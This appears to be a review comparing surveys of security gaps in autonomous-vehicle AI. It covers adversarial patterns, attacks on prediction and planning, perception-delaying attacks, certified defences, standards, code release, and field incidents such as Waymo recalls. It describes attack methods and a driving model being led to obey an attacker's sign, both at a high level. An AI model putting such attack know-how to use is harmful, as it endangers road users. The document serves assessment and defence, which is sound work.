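Shen and Khan measure most of the gaps they report by the share of papers that cover a subject. A low share shows that researchers have neglected the subject, but the subject may be easy or not worth much effort. For example, Khan and colleagues note that hardly anyone has connected attacks on radar to errors in lane detection. That may be because radar is poor at detecting painted lines, so cars don't usually rely on it to find their lane. Khan and colleagues say that a blank in their diagram doesn't show whether an attack is possible.

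A problem can also remain unsolved after hundreds of papers. The most common attack method in Shen's survey, used in half of the attacks, was changing the surface pattern of an object. But only three of the eight defence papers in the survey tested their defence against an attacker who had adapted to it.

Assurance of learned components is unsolved, and more research might never solve it completely. Ullrich and colleagues doubt that a general proof of safety is a sensible goal, and add that even the effect of using several redundant models remains unclear.

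Some items are too broad to be useful. Besides their seven open issues, Giannaros and colleagues list challenges that include pedestrian detection, path planning and motion control. These make up most of the task of driving, and they don't specify what a solution would have to achieve.

An assessor can test resistance to attacks on sensor fusion by commissioning a team that knows how the vehicle combines data from its several sensors. The team would attack the vehicle while it is moving and report how often the attacks succeed. No single test would establish that a neural network is safe, so the assessor has to limit where and how fast the car drives, and monitor it after release.

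### Which early problems have moved?

| Problem, and who raised it | What has happened since | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No international standards for autonomous vehicle safety and security (Cui, 2019) | ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UN rules | Standards exist, but leave much to the assessor |
| No attacks on prediction or planning in modular systems (Shen, 2022) | Zhang and colleagues list six papers from 2022 to 2025 | Studied, mostly in simulation or carefully chosen scenes |
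| No attacks on availability (Shen, 2022) | Attacks that slow down camera or LiDAR processing | Studied, with few tests on complete vehicles |
| No certified defences for driving AI (Shen, 2022) | Researchers have applied certification to systems that combine sensors | Started, far from covering a whole car |
| Few vehicle-level tests (Shen, 2022) | Tests on commercial cars and on small vehicles running full driving software | Still rare |
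| Little public code (Shen, 2022) | Lambertenghi and colleagues found no public material for 80% of studies | No clear improvement |

Of the open problems, standards have changed the most. In 2023, Giannaros and colleagues still described a lack of universal standards. This was partly out of date, because ISO/SAE 21434 had been published in 2021 and ISO 21448 in 2022, although neither sets a single worldwide pass mark for driverless cars.

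Work on prediction and planning advanced quickly, partly because the researchers who had identified the gap began working on it. Wan, Shen and others from the 2022 survey reported flaws that cause open-source planning software to stop a vehicle because of boxes at the roadside. Attacks on availability have also become more serious. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which an attack delayed perception by more than 8 seconds in some cases. At 40 km/h, a car would travel almost 90 metres before it could act on what its sensors had recorded.

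Shen and colleagues found that 7 of 34 papers from security conferences (21%) had released their code, and Lambertenghi's figure implies about 20% for studies of simulators. These figures suggest that outsiders still can't repeat most of the work in either field, but because the fields differ, they don't prove that the rate of code release has stayed the same.

### Recalls, remote assistance and end-to-end models

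The five general lists were not designed to include evidence from fleets on the road. Khan and colleagues searched academic databases for terms such as "LiDAR spoofing" and included only peer-reviewed papers. That is a sensible way to find attacks, but it would exclude a recall report about cars that pass stopped school buses. The lists mention software updates mainly as a way to deliver protection or as a possible target, but an update can also cause dangerous driving without any attacker, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

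The surveys treat remote assistance similarly. Shen and colleagues named it as a target in 2022, but they were concerned about someone hijacking the link. The link was working and authorised staff were using it when the backlog built up during San Francisco's power cut and when a vehicle in Austin was given a wrong answer about a school bus.

The oldest list, by Cui and colleagues, comes closest to covering these events because it includes construction zones and failed traffic signals among the causes of accidents. They recommend more warning signs for construction zones, which would not have been enough in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The later surveys cover attacks, so they leave out failures that nobody caused on purpose.

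No survey lists end-to-end models as an open problem, mainly because of the scope each one set. Shen and colleagues included a few attacks on such models but wrote in 2022 that industry used them only for demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues exclude them, along with driving systems built on large general-purpose models. By December 2025, Waymo was describing a large driving model trained end to end. The table's empty row would include problems such as a driving model obeying an attacker's sign or failing when a familiar route changes slightly.
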